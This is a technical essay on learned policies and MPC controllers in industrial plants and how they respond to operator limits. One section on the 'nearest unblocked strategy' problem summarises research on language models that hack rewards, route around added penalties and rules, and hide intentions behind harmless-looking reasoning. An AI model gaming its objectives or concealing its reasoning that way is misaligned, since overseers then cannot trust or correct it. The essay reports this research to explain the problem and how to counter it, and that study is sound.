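Suppose the policy corrects a shortfall by adding it to its previous target. With u3 clamped, y1 stays at 0.3, which is 0.7 short of the desired 1.0, so the policy raises the target to 1.7, then 2.4, then 3.1. After an hour the target is 9.4 and y1 is still at 0.3. This is the same windup that occurs in a PID loop, but one layer higher. When the operator releases u3, the MPC controller immediately starts raising y1 towards 9.4.

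A policy that outputs the same target every time does not wind up, but a clamp can still cause it to model the plant incorrectly. If its input includes past targets and measurements, a target of 1 followed by a rise of only 0.3 looks the same as a disturbance of −0.7. If it keeps learning during operation, it may learn that raising the target above 0.3 has no effect and keep avoiding higher targets after the clamp is removed.

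The simplest remedy is for the lower layer to return the target it can achieve, so that the policy starts its next calculation from 0.3. This should be the steady-state value the controller calculates, not the latest measurement. If y1 takes 40 minutes to settle, it will have moved only part of the way after five minutes even without a clamp, and a policy that receives the measurement could treat the slow response as a clamp.

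Returning 0.3 to the policy stops the windup, but that number doesn't indicate the cause of the shortfall or whether a different pair of targets would work better.

### Passing the limiting constraint upward

A patent for two layers of MPC, *Cascaded model predictive control with abstracting constraint boundaries* (2023), supplies the missing information. Its upper controller optimizes the whole plant with a coarse planning model, and each lower controller runs one process unit with a detailed model. The patent describes how to build the method into Honeywell's Profit Executive software. One cycle works like this:

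1. The upper controller sends targets for the variables that the two layers share.
2. The lower controller calculates the best resting point for its own unit.
3. It then calculates how far it can go from that point towards the target in a straight line.
4. It returns the constraints that stopped it, and no others.
5. The upper controller adds these constraints to its own problem, optimizes again and sends new targets.

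The third step is itself an optimization. If p is the unit's own best point and t is the target, the lower controller solves:

maximize f, subject to 0 ≤ f ≤ 1, with the shared variables at p + f(t − p) and every MV and CV within its limits

An f of 1 means the target is reachable. In the patent's example, a shared variable must stay between 5 and 10, and its target is 11. The lower controller returns the upper limit of 10 and omits the lower limit of 5, which doesn't keep the variable from reaching 11.

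In the small plant with u3 clamped, f is 0.3. The limit that stops the controller is u1's, but the upper layer deals only in y1 and y2, so the lower controller has to translate it. Holding y1 and y2 at given values requires u1 to move by 10y1 − 9y2, so the constraint it returns is:

10y1 − 9y2 ≤ 3

This is more useful than the number 0.3 because it shows that y1 can still rise by 1 if y2 is allowed to rise by 0.78. Suppose a unit of y1 earns 10, a unit of y2 above its old value costs 2, and the inputs cost almost nothing. Under the clamp, the old targets earn 3 and the new ones earn about 8.4.

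Separate bounds on each shared variable would not be enough. If y2 may rise by up to 1, y1 can rise by up to 1.2 and y2 can stay where it is, but not both at once. The patented method therefore passes the whole inequality upward whenever a constraint involves more than one shared variable. It also returns constraints that are close to their limits but not at them, because the set of constraints might otherwise change back and forth from one cycle to the next.

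An operator's clamp needs no special treatment in this scheme because it is one more limit in the lower controller. While the clamp is active, the targets settle on the boundary it creates instead of continuing to move beyond it. This may take more than one cycle, because the lower controller reports only the constraints it meets on the way to the current target, and the next target may run into others. The patent includes no results from a plant.

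The scheme also requires the upper layer to add an inequality to its calculation, which a policy network cannot do. Designers could include the returned constraints in the policy's input, but they would then have to train it on many possible constraints, and the lower layer was supposed to remove that burden. They could instead learn the value of each target and search for the best one that satisfies the returned constraints, much as the cooling controller of Luo and colleagues searches among permitted actions. With only two or three targets to choose, the search would be small. The learned values would still have to account for a clamp that lasts beyond the next step.

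### Checking a target before sending it

A reference governor sits between the policy and the controller and replaces an unreachable target with a reachable one. *Consensus of Multi-agent System via Constrained Invariant Set* (2020) says the governor keeps the reference as close as possible to the requested value while the system satisfies its constraints at all times. With u3 clamped and y2 held, the governor would change a target of 1 to 0.3. This is action projection applied to targets, and it causes the same aliasing unless the policy also receives the changed target.

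*Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions* (Berkel, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) lets the upper layer itself check whether a target is feasible. The lower controller is an MPC with hard limits on inputs and soft limits on everything else. For any starting state and series of targets, it can calculate the smallest total violation of the soft limits, which is zero if the targets are feasible. If the small plant had to bring y1 within 0.1 of a target of 1 but could reach only 0.3, the violation would be 0.6 at each step after it settled.

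Solving that problem for every candidate target would take too long, so Berkel and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the answer. The upper layer adds the network's predicted violation, multiplied by a weight, to its own cost function. It has no access to the lower controller's model or constraints, so this method would suit a plant that buys its policy from one company and its MPC from another.

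Berkel and colleagues developed the method for automated driving, where a planner sends a path to a motion controller. They prove that if the exact violation is zero at the start, the lower controller can satisfy all its constraints for the whole run, provided the plant behaves like the model. The trained network only approximates this violation. Its inputs are the state and the targets, so for a plant it would also need the operator's limits as inputs, or it would be out of date as soon as an operator changed one.

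### Training with the lower controller in the loop

The policy can also learn what the lower layer does with its targets, if the lower layer runs during training. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay, 2025) tried this on a simulated air separation unit, which cools air and distils it to produce nitrogen. The unit can store liquid nitrogen, so it saves money by producing more when electricity is cheap.

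Two learned policies were compared over a day of 15-minute steps. One set four inputs directly. The other set only the production rate, and a linear MPC controller adjusted the inputs to follow it. The policy with the MPC controller learned a good strategy in about 4,000 steps, while the direct policy needed nearly 7,000. Both kept the product pure enough and shifted production away from expensive hours. At hour 20, the direct policy let a temperature difference in the column's heat exchanger fall below its minimum, which the MPC controller prevented in the other design.

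The task required the storage tank to be half full at the end of the day. Neither policy achieved this, although the one with MPC came closer. The MPC controller could not have corrected the problem because it was designed to follow the production rate it received, and a rate that is feasible every hour can still empty the tank by evening.

Bloor, White and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Terminal Constraints in Data-Driven Demand Response Scheduling*, traced the problem to the delay between an early decision and its effect on the final tank level. They divided a three-day run into periods of about 4.5 hours and the tank into 40 levels. Their method learns from earlier runs which levels can follow which and how much each transition earns. It then works backwards from the end of the run to assign a value to each level in each period. During training, the policy receives extra reward for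 moving towards a higher-value level.

Halfway through 80 training runs, the standard policy still finished with far too little in storage, while policies trained with the new method finished near the required level. By the end, all the methods generally met the requirement, so the new method mainly sped up training, by about 5,000 steps. The prices were the same in every run. The values also depend on which transitions occurred earlier. If an operator capped the compressor, the policy would keep aiming for tank levels the plant could no longer reach, at least until enough new runs had changed the averages.

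These studies trained only the policy and used an existing lower controller. *Coordinating Planning and Tracking in Layered Control Policies via Actor-Critic Learning* (2024) uses learning to coordinate the two layers, and its upper layer outputs a full trajectory instead of a single target. This approach is harder to apply in a refinery, where engineers would be reluctant to let training alter an MPC controller that operators already trust.

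### The recipe experiments

In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) use conventional PID loops as the lower layer in a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Operators usually run such reactors by a recipe, a fixed sequence of instructions such as "increase the feed at this rate until the reactor holds this much". The PID loops hold the temperature while each instruction runs.

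The recipe had three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, including feed rates, temperature setpoints, the tuning of the main temperature controller and the conditions for ending a phase. At the start of each phase, the policy set that phase's numbers based on the reactor's current state. Brandner and Lucia trained recipe policies for three objectives (more product, a shorter batch, or both) and tested the best policy for each on 50 batches with new starting conditions. None of the three violated a constraint, and each finished, on average, more than an hour sooner than a reasonable fixed recipe.

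Policies that moved the feed and cooling directly did much worse. Of the 288 trained, only 58 completed all 50 batches within the five-hour limit, and only two of those violated constraints in less than 5% of the recorded states. The better of the two violated them in 1.54% of states and was still slower than the fixed recipe.

Some of the good performance comes from the recipe's structure, which Brandner and Lucia took from the behaviour of an MPC controller with an exact model. The direct policies had to learn that structure. The tests showed no violations, but this doesn't guarantee that none will occur, because PID loops keep the temperature within its limit only indirectly, through their tuning.

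The main drawback for an operator who wants to intervene is that the policy makes no decisions during a phase. If an operator limits the cooling water partway through the second phase, the policy cannot respond until the third, and it cannot respond at all to a change made during the third. Designers could add a rule that ends the phase and calls the policy again whenever someone changes a limit.

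In all these experiments, the limits stayed the same throughout. There seems to be no published test in which an operator changed a limit while a learned policy was setting targets for an MPC controller. The closest case is probably Luo and colleagues' work on cooling plants, where the learned controller sent setpoints to conventional loops. Building managers chose the values in some of its constraints and could change them over time, and the building's own control system could alter an action for safety before passing it to the equipment. The paper does not report separately how the controller performed after such changes.

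### What a supplier says about operator limits

Refineries already use learned controllers of this kind. The most detailed public descriptions come from Imubit, which sells them, so the claims below are the supplier's own. Imubit says in *Videos* that more than 100 of its controllers run in closed loop. According to Imubit's *AI Process Optimization*, the neural controller preferably works above an existing MPC system and sends it new targets every 2 to 10 minutes, though it can also write directly to the plant's basic control system. In *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, Tan (2026), an Imubit employee, explains that the company first trains a model on years of plant data and then trains the controller on that model by trial and error.

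Imubit says operators can change its controller's limits while it runs. *Operations Center* describes a screen for entering constraints and move-size limits, and *Deep Learning Process control* describes operators constraining the network in real time. Software outside the network also blocks any setpoint beyond an MV's bounds. If an MV is already outside its bounds, the controller moves it back gradually and switches itself off if this takes too many steps. Setting a limit that a sticking valve cannot reach could therefore cause the whole controller to switch off.

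To prevent windup, the Imubit controller allows only setpoint changes that narrow the gap between setpoint and measurement once that gap exceeds a threshold. In the small plant, a threshold below 0.7 would have kept the target at 1 instead of letting it climb to 9.4. However, the rule could also hold back a target on a slow variable when nothing is blocking it, because the measurement takes time to catch up with the setpoint.

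According to Imubit, operators can freeze (switch off) a variable while the controller runs only if the company trained the controller for this. The controller then stops using the variable for control but still includes its value in predictions. Freezing any other variable requires retraining the controller.

In an Imubit patent, *Controller training based on historical data*, Cohen and Cohen (2021) write that when a user sets bounds on a manipulated variable (MV), the controller is "aware of the restriction" and compensates with the remaining MVs. They describe training with varying targets and bounds, which could teach a network to respond to a new bound. But they describe no training runs in which someone holds an MV by hand, and they report no test of the compensation. They do suggest simulating the effect of overriding different groups of MVs, which would be a sensible check before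 an operator overrides them in the plant.

Imubit also stresses that its controller is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same move. This makes a fault easier to reproduce, but it does not affect whether the move is good under limits that are new to the controller.

Independent evidence is scarce. In PTQ (2025), an engineer at the Big West Oil refinery and an Imubit manager describe a controller on a column that removes light material from diesel. The diesel's flash point, the lowest temperature at which it gives off flammable vapour, must meet a required minimum, and the refinery had been keeping it 5 to 10°F above that. The new system cut this margin by about 4 to 5°F. Much of the improvement seems to come from a better estimate of the flash point, which gave operators the confidence to lower the target themselves. The article gives no results from when operators had frozen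 an input.

The cooling trials are better documented, but the developers ran those too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an outside review, describes them as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. No comparable refinery trial is public, so the suppliers' statements about operator limits are best treated as a list of features to test.

### Compared with a single constraint-aware policy

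Both designs can keep every MV within hard limits, because engineers can clip the actions of a single policy that receives the limits as inputs. A lower MPC layer has the advantage that it can recalculate the other variables' moves for any new combination of limits without retraining. How well it protects the CVs depends on its model and the MVs it can still adjust, while a single policy's protection depends entirely on its training.

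The single policy could earn more profit because it can learn nonlinear effects that a linear MPC model leaves out. In the example above, a well-trained single policy would go directly to the targets worth 8.4, while the two-layer design earns 3 if its policy is not given the clamp. The experiments favour two layers, however. The air separation policies had similar electricity costs, and the direct reactor policies were slower and less safe. But those direct policies did not receive changing limits, so nobody has yet compared the two designs when operators change the limits.

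Faults are easier to trace with two layers, provided the system records the requested target, the achievable target and the limiting constraint. If the requested and achievable targets differ, the constraint identifies the clamp that caused the difference. If they match and the plant is still losing money, the first thing to check is the policy's choice of target. With a single policy, engineers see only its moves and have to work out the reasons for them by changing its inputs in a simulator.

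The second layer can also cause errors because an operator may now be able to enter a limit in two places. Imubit notes that engineers sometimes have to copy the MPC system's CVs into the neural controller. If they copy the measurements but not the limits, and an operator clamps a variable on the familiar MPC screen, the plant stays within the new limit but the policy keeps choosing targets based on the old range.

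## How optimizers work around an added constraint

An optimizer receives an operator's new limit but not the reason for it, so it can satisfy the limit exactly and still undo what the operator was trying to achieve. In the small plant, when the operator lowers u1 by 1, the controller follows the compensation rule and raises u2 by 1.05 and u3 by 0.05, which keeps y1 and y2 on target. This is the right response if the operator lowered u1 because its valve was sticking.

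Suppose instead that the operator lowered u1 to relieve a cooling system whose load is the sum of u1 and u2. The cut in u1 reduces the load by 1, but the rise in u2 adds 1.05, so the load ends up 0.05 higher than before the override.

The controller makes the same moves in compensation and substitution. The moves are compensation if they keep a controlled variable where the operator still wants it, and substitution if they restore the effect the operator meant to stop. Because the controller's records look the same in both cases, an engineer has to ask the operator which quantity the override was supposed to change and then check where that quantity settles.

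In this plant, an operator who needs a lower cooling load has to relax the CV limits as well as lower u1. A move in u3 raises one CV by as much as it lowers the other, so the sum of y1 and y2 depends only on u1 and u2 (it changes by 2u1 + 1.9u2). Reducing the cooling load by 1 therefore lowers that sum by about 2, unless u1 rises by 19 and u2 falls by 20.

### A cap that changes almost nothing

An optimizer can also substitute purely for profit, with no CV to hold. Take a separate example with three inputs that cannot be negative and share a capacity of 10. The optimizer maximizes this profit:

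3u1 + 2.8u2 + u3, subject to u1 + u2 + u3 ≤ 10

The first two inputs also cause some harm, such as wear on a furnace, equal to u1 + 0.95u2. The model does not include it. An operator who notices the wear and sees u1 at 10 will probably cap u1. The table compares that cap with two other limits:

| Added limit | u1 | u2 | u3 | Profit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
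| u1 at most 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 28.4 | 9.6 |
| u1 and u2 at most 2 each | 2 | 2 | 6 | 17.6 | 3.9 |
| Harm at most 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 4 |

The first cap reduces u1 by 80% and the harm by 4%. To an operator watching only u1, the override appears to have worked.

Shadow prices explain the result. A shadow price is the same quantity as the Lagrange multiplier that Vargan and colleagues used to rank operators' limits. Amaldi's lecture slides, *Foundations of Operations Research*, describe it as the most a company would pay for one more unit of a resource.

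The cap on u1 has a shadow price of 0.2, because each unit of capacity it takes from u1 goes to u2, which earns 2.8 instead of 3. Moving 8 units reduces earnings by 1.6, and the optimizer continues almost as before. But each unit moved removes only 0.05 of harm, so the plant loses 4 in earnings for every unit of harm it avoids. The limit on harm has a shadow price of 2, because the optimizer moves capacity from u1 to u3, losing 2 and removing a full unit of harm for each unit moved. The cap therefore reduces total earnings only a little, but it loses twice as much as the harm limit per unit of harm removed.

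A low shadow price on a cap means that the optimizer has a nearly as profitable substitute, which may or may not be harmful. If u2 caused no wear, the cap on u1 would still have a shadow price of 0.2, but the harm would fall all the way to 2. Shadow prices also depend on the other limits. If the operator caps u2 as well, the shadow price of the cap on u1 rises from 0.2 to 2, because the next substitute, u3, is less profitable.

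An engineer can work out which inputs are responsible for a shadow price. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, give this formula for the prices of the active CV limits in a controller with a linear steady-state optimizer:

λᵀ = c_uᵀ G_A⁻¹

Here c_u lists the economic value of each MV that is not at a limit, and G_A contains the gains from those MVs to the CVs that are at their limits. With harm limited to 4, allowing one more unit of harm would raise u1 by 1 and lower u3 by 1, so the price is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1), or 2. Siang and O'Connor use the separate terms of this sum to pair each active limit with the MV that mainly holds it. In the example, u1 fills the shared capacity before the cap and u2 fills it afterwards. A display of these pairs would show the substitution, but someone would still have to know that u2 also wears out the furnace.

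### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers call a more general form of this problem "nearest unblocked strategy". An article of that name on Arbital, an online reference site, describes an AI system whose decision rule ranks some action X as best. The programmers dislike X and add a penalty P that they think covers everything like it. The next-best action may then be X′, the action most similar to X that does not trigger P.

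The article's example is an AI system that tries to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalize that, the system turns to cocaine. When they penalize a list of drugs, it looks for a new drug not on the list. When they penalize all forced drugging by the AI itself, it plans to build a separate machine or pay people to do it. After each patch, the system behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find another option.

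Arbital gives three conditions under which to expect this. First, the system must be searching for actions that lead to a goal, so that whatever made X attractive also makes X′ attractive. Second, the range of possible actions must be too complicated for anyone to list all of X's neighbours. In noughts and crosses, someone who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can do that for every chemical that affects mood. Third, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. A chess program does not need endless patches, because the rules define a win completely. Arbital concludes that it is safer to let a system choose among approved strategies than to let it use any strategy that isn't banned.

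The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this seemed basically right, but that it counted mainly against systems that maximize an explicit goal with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions. Christiano thought such systems looked "totally doomed" for many reasons, and that reasonable people would build something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems would search for the best option in a complicated domain. Yudkowsky expected that such systems would, including the alternatives Christiano preferred.

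Industrial plants already use the design that Christiano rejected. Their MPC controllers maximize an explicit objective, and operators add ad hoc limits on every shift.

### Learning the purpose from the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong proposed that a system could treat patches as examples and learn the general rule behind them, so that programmers wouldn't have to block each workaround separately. For example, if a cleaning robot is forbidden to break white vases and then breaks a blue one, its programmers forbid that too, and the robot could learn from both patches not to break vases of any colour. Armstrong hoped that enough varied patches, such as not vacuuming the cat and not using bleach on paintings, might let a system infer restrictions that nobody had written down. He left open whether this is possible, and whether the system might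 learn to manipulate people instead.

One commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn simple, smooth rules, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for every colour. Another replied that the simplest rule is not always the intended one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, for example, "get the button pressed" may fit the data better than the goal they had in mind. Armstrong sided with the second commenter and by then no longer really agreed with the original post. A third commenter thought the patches in the example were unrealistically narrow, since people who know a system well usually write patches at a sensible level of generality.

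In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found that damaged warships could swap places with the fuel tenders behind them. The organizers changed the rules to make this less useful, but the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole let a fleet sink its own damaged ships so that they would not slow it down.

A learning system could infer little from plant records about why operators cap variables. If an operator caps u1 and later u2, the reason could be to limit furnace wear, to conserve a shared material that is running short, or simply to run the plant more gently. Engineers would probably learn more by asking operators to choose a reason from a short list when they enter a limit than by collecting a large archive of unexplained caps.

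### How far the comparison holds for a plant

An MPC controller meets Arbital's first condition because it searches for the most profitable permitted operating point. It also meets the third whenever its objective leaves out something that matters, and a missing constraint is a common reason for overriding a variable.

The second condition holds only in part. A controller has a fixed set of MVs, so it eventually runs out of substitutes. In the example, two caps are enough, although the resulting profit of 17.6 is slightly below the 17.8 the plant could earn with the same harm. The plant's possible side effects are much harder to list than its inputs, because they include every output that nobody measures or models.

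A plant controller's substitutions are also predictable. Its model and objective stay fixed until an engineer changes them, so anyone with a copy of both can solve the problem under a proposed limit and see how the controller would respond. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) explains MPC moves partly by solving the problem again under changed conditions to check whether a constraint caused the move. It notes that this requires explicit access to the optimization problem, and it leaves learned black-box controllers to future work.

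A learned policy is harder to inspect but not always more likely to substitute. A clipped policy that has finished training and does not observe the limits cannot search for a replacement for u1, and it moves the other inputs only through its usual response to new measurements. Substitution becomes likely if the policy trained with varying limits, keeps learning during the override, or searches for the best permitted action at every step, as Luo and colleagues' cooling controller does. In the first two cases, engineers can learn what the policy will do only by running it.

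### Penalties and rules in AI experiments

Recent experiments on language models show the same pattern in systems that are still training. Most concern reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write replies as a counsellor. A second network, the reward model, scored each reply by predicting how much a psychologist would like it. The score kept rising, but results on a separate benchmark eventually fell because the model had picked up habits that the reward model overvalued. The researchers added about 15,000 examples of these habits to the reward model's original 30,000 or so training examples and started again. The score rose and the benchmark results fell as before, but the model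 had picked up mostly different habits.

Adding penalties throughout training worked better. Every five steps, another language model looked for new habits and wrote penalties for them. Near the end of training, the benchmark score was 3.84, compared with 3.39 without penalties. Some of the most common habits never disappeared completely, and the method can only penalize habits that have already appeared in the model's output.

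In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models in simulated versions of public regulations. Whenever a model found a strategy that obeyed a rule but defeated its purpose, the system added a new rule to close the gap. Over long runs, later strategies often kept the same mechanism and only fitted the wording of the new rules better. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first success but hardly changed how many known loopholes the model eventually found. The researchers blame patches that addressed a strategy's visible form rather than its mechanism, a flaw the cap on u1 shares. They caution that their simulator simplifies real institutions and that other defences might work.

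Adding a constraint sometimes makes unwanted behaviour harder to see. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which heavy penalties on bad reasoning caused models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking reasoning, although lighter pressure could help. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for models that behave badly after training on harmful examples. The remedies removed or greatly reduced the problem on standard tests, but it returned when the test questions resembled the original training data. An MPC controller has nothing comparable to hidden reasoning, but a limit that works under the conditions engineers tested may fail under others.

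Older cases follow the same pattern. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts, including one about simulated agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders first won by running away across an endless plain. After the researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving the area, both sides exploited errors in the simulated physics. But a single fix can be enough. An agent learning to play a Pokémon game was rewarded for seeing new images, so it stopped to watch moving flowers and water. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the map.

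Two other studies had more success with restrictions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tighter controls on what models could reach cut the rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed almost the same share of tasks. The most effective single measure reduced cheating by 41.5%, and all the measures together reduced it by 87.7%. Similarly, capping both u1 and u2 works far better than capping either alone. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty for detected cheating brought the cheating rate below 20% in the most susceptible model, while real performance continued to improve. Restrictions seem to work when they cover most of the routes to an unwanted result, or when the system can detect that result directly.

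### Limiting the harm instead of one input

The most direct remedy is to limit the outcome. In the example, limiting the harm to 4 holds it at 4 whichever inputs the optimizer uses, and leaves a profit of 18. In a real controller, this means adding the missing CV, with gains from every MV that affects it.

The constraint's gains have to be roughly right. Suppose engineers estimate the harm as u1 + 0.5u2 and limit that to 4. The optimizer then chooses 8 units of u2 and 2 of u3, for a profit of 24.4. It has shifted to u2, whose harm the model underestimates, so the true harm is 7.6 rather than the estimated 4. Any estimated gain above 0.9 for u2 would have led to the right choice. If a sensor measures the harm, the controller's usual correction can gradually bring the true value back to 4, but the error remains if there is no sensor.

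Measuring new gains takes a plant test, and an operator with a worn furnace may not be able to wait for one. Engineers can instead define a calculated CV as the sum u1 + u2, which is quicker because its gains are exactly 1 and 1 by definition and need no test. Limiting this sum to 4 gives the same solution as limiting the harm to 4. Engineers only need to know which inputs contribute to the harm and that those inputs contribute to a similar degree.

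Adding a penalty for harm to the objective is less reliable when the problem is linear. At any penalty below 2 per unit of harm, the optimizer still puts all its capacity into u1 and the harm stays at 10. At any penalty above 2, it puts everything into u3 and the harm drops to zero. No penalty makes a harm of 4 the only optimum, so a limit suits this problem better. Changing the economic costs in the objective is the right fix if they were wrong to begin with. Siang and O'Connor list wrongly configured economic costs among the main reasons that plant staff clamp variables or switch the controller off, and a clamp leaves the wrong costs in place for the next input.

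### Penalizing distance from the old operating point

If nobody knows which inputs cause the harm, engineers can discourage the optimizer from changing the others much at all. For example, they can subtract this penalty from the profit, where the plant was at u1 = 10 and u2 = u3 = 0 before the override:

w[(u1 − 10)² + u2² + u3²]

With u1 capped at 2, the result depends heavily on the weight w:

| Weight w | u2 | u3 | Profit before penalty | Harm |
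|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 28.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.75 | 25.25 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1 | 14.8 | 4.7 |

A small weight has no effect. Increasing it enough reduces the harm but also discourages u3, which is harmless, and leaves 4.2 units of capacity unused. The plant could earn about 19 with a direct limit of 4.7 on the harm.

The penalty also interferes with useful compensation. In the small plant with two CVs, suppose the operator lowers u1 by 1 and the controller penalizes squared changes in u2 and u3 as heavily as squared errors in the CVs. Then y1 and y2 settle 0.37 and 0.35 below their targets. If the operator changed u1 because of a sticking valve, the penalty would cause these errors without any benefit.

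Experiments on language models suggest that similar methods mostly delay workarounds rather than prevent them. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restricted training updates to directions taken from a clean reference, which delayed the use of shortcuts. In the simulated regulations of Liu and colleagues, penalizing departure from the original model made little difference. A delay may be enough in a plant, where an override often needs to last only until an engineer arrives. If the penalty were permanent, the plant would lose much of the profit that the optimizer exists to find.

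### Previewing the new optimum

The easiest precaution is to solve the steady-state problem with the proposed limit before sending it to the controller. The operator would see that capping u1 at 2 raises u2 by 8 and lowers profit by only 1.6. Someone who knows the furnace would recognize the rise in u2 as a problem, even if they had never written down a constraint on wear. In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues found that their constraints interacted unexpectedly, and they needed the building specialists' help to adjust them until the results made sense. A preview lets operators judge one proposed limit at a time in the same way.

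They should preview the correction too. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) found that testing scoring rules only once left any loophole that remained after the first rewrite, and that testing the rewritten rules again closed it. The most common loophole across its runs was wrong or unsafe content that no rule penalized, and a missing rule is much like a missing CV. In the plant example, the second preview would show u3 rising by 6 and nothing else increasing.

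A preview can become outdated even if the limit stays the same. Suppose u2 earns only 0.9 when the operator caps u1. The optimizer then moves the spare capacity to u3, and the preview shows the harm falling to an acceptable 2. If u2 later earns 2.8, the optimizer switches to u2 and the harm returns to 9.6. The control system should repeat the preview whenever prices or other limits change while the override lasts.

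Records of which MV normally holds which limit can help show when someone should look again. Siang and O'Connor calculated these pairs every minute for 200 days on a controller with 30 MVs and 63 CVs. Each MV's three most frequent states covered more than 99% of the observations, where being at its own limit or out of service also counts as a state. A pair outside those three soon after an override would be a good reason to call an engineer. This check would miss a substitution that uses a familiar pair, so the operator still needs to watch the quantity the override was meant to reduce.

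For a learned policy, the preview has to be a simulation that runs long enough for the plant to settle. If the policy keeps learning while the limit is in force, engineers have to repeat the simulation after each update, because the new version may use inputs that the old one did not.

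## What operators know about a partly overridden plant

Control room operators are responsible for the whole plant, including the part the optimizer still controls. They therefore need situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1995: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In a partial override, operators have to perceive which variables the optimizer can still move, understand why it is moving them, and project where the plant will settle.

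All three are harder than when the whole plant is in manual or automatic:

| Level | Full manual | Full automatic | Partial override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Every input stays where the operator put it | The optimizer may move any input | Some inputs are free, and others are fixed in different ways |
| Understanding | An output changes because of a disturbance or the operator's own action | Inputs move to keep outputs within limits or to earn money | Inputs may also move to make up for a fixed one |
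| Projecting | Each move has its ordinary gain | Outputs should stay within their limits | The result depends on which inputs are fixed and which outputs have priority |

It is hard even to see why an MV isn't moving. An operator may have frozen or clamped it, its PID loop may be in manual, its valve may be fully open, or the optimizer may be holding it at a limit because that is most profitable. These cases look much the same on a trend but call for different responses.

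Operators' projections become less reliable because what they learn in one state may be wrong in another. In the small plant, the effect of u2 on y1 was −0.1 when the operator froze u3 but +1.9 when the operator froze u1.

### Clamps that outlast their reason

A faulty instrument or an unusual operating condition can take days or weeks to return to normal. By then several shifts have passed, and people may forget to widen the limits again. Each limit left narrowed gives the controller one less degree of freedom, and it may then cut the feed rate to stay within its other limits.

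In Elnawawi's 2020 thesis, *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control*, staff at the Burnaby refinery described incorrect clamps as an everyday problem. Clamps and instrument faults caused trouble much more often than model errors, although the thesis gives no count. *Best practices improve control system performance*, in Oil & Gas Journal, also reports that limits pinched by operators are not uncommon and that managers are left to explain the missing benefits.

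Forgetting to remove a correction can have a similar effect. The refinery estimates the light material in one product from a temperature and corrects the estimate with readings from a gas chromatograph, which measures composition. When the chromatograph is offline, an operator has to remove the correction by hand. If nobody does, the estimate may drift to a limit, and the controller will start moving other inputs to correct an error that exists only in the estimate.

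A clamp on one variable can disturb another that it doesn't directly affect. In Elnawawi's example, which has three MVs and four CVs, CV3 drops from its upper limit. Only MV2 affects CV3, and MV2 is free to move. But MV2 also affects CV4, which the controller holds with MV1, and MV1 affects CV1. The only other input that can correct CV1 is MV3, and someone has clamped its low limit. An engineer who didn't know the process would have to check all seven variables to find the cause. On the real controller, a single variable can have about 30 nonzero gains.

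Even an operator who finds the clamp may not know whether to remove it. If nobody recorded the reason for it, the operator cannot tell whether the sticking valve has been repaired. Widening the limit could upset the plant during that operator's shift, while leaving it alone costs a little profit that nobody will notice. Each shift therefore has a reason to leave old clamps in place and add its own, which probably helps explain how the cracker Boder described ended up with no freedom.

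### The MPC Elucidator

Honeywell's MPC Elucidator was an early attempt to redesign the controller's screens around what operators need to know. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (*The MPC elucidator*, 2002) began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people have to notice, work out and decide in their jobs. They found that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, were poorly suited to monitoring the controller, diagnosing problems or making changes.

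MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a lecture that uses the Elucidator as a case study, reproduces two of the old screens. One has about 30 fields for a single CV, a temperature in a catalytic cracker, including its current value (579.3), predicted resting value (581.36) and high limit (600). The operator has to find these three numbers among tuning weights and update settings, work out the margin, and then open another page for the next variable. The other screen is a gain table with 15 CVs, 10 MVs and one DV.

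Guerlain, Jamieson and Bullemer, three of the four people behind the Elucidator, also hold a Honeywell patent, *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same* (2005), which appears to describe the same design. The patent lists further problems with the old displays. Trend plots took up so much of the screen that users had to look at variables one after another. Engineers were the main users of the gain table, because it gave operators too little help in solving problems. Some screens showed limits graphically, but they drew each kind of limit separately, and users had to go elsewhere to change them.

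The redesign puts three areas on one screen. The first is an overview, meant especially for operators starting a shift. It shows a small icon for each variable, grouped by equipment. Each icon has a line in one of seven shapes, such as flat, rising steadily or rising ever more slowly. When the plant is steady, all the lines are flat, so a variable that starts to move stands out. Colour shows how close each variable is to its limits.

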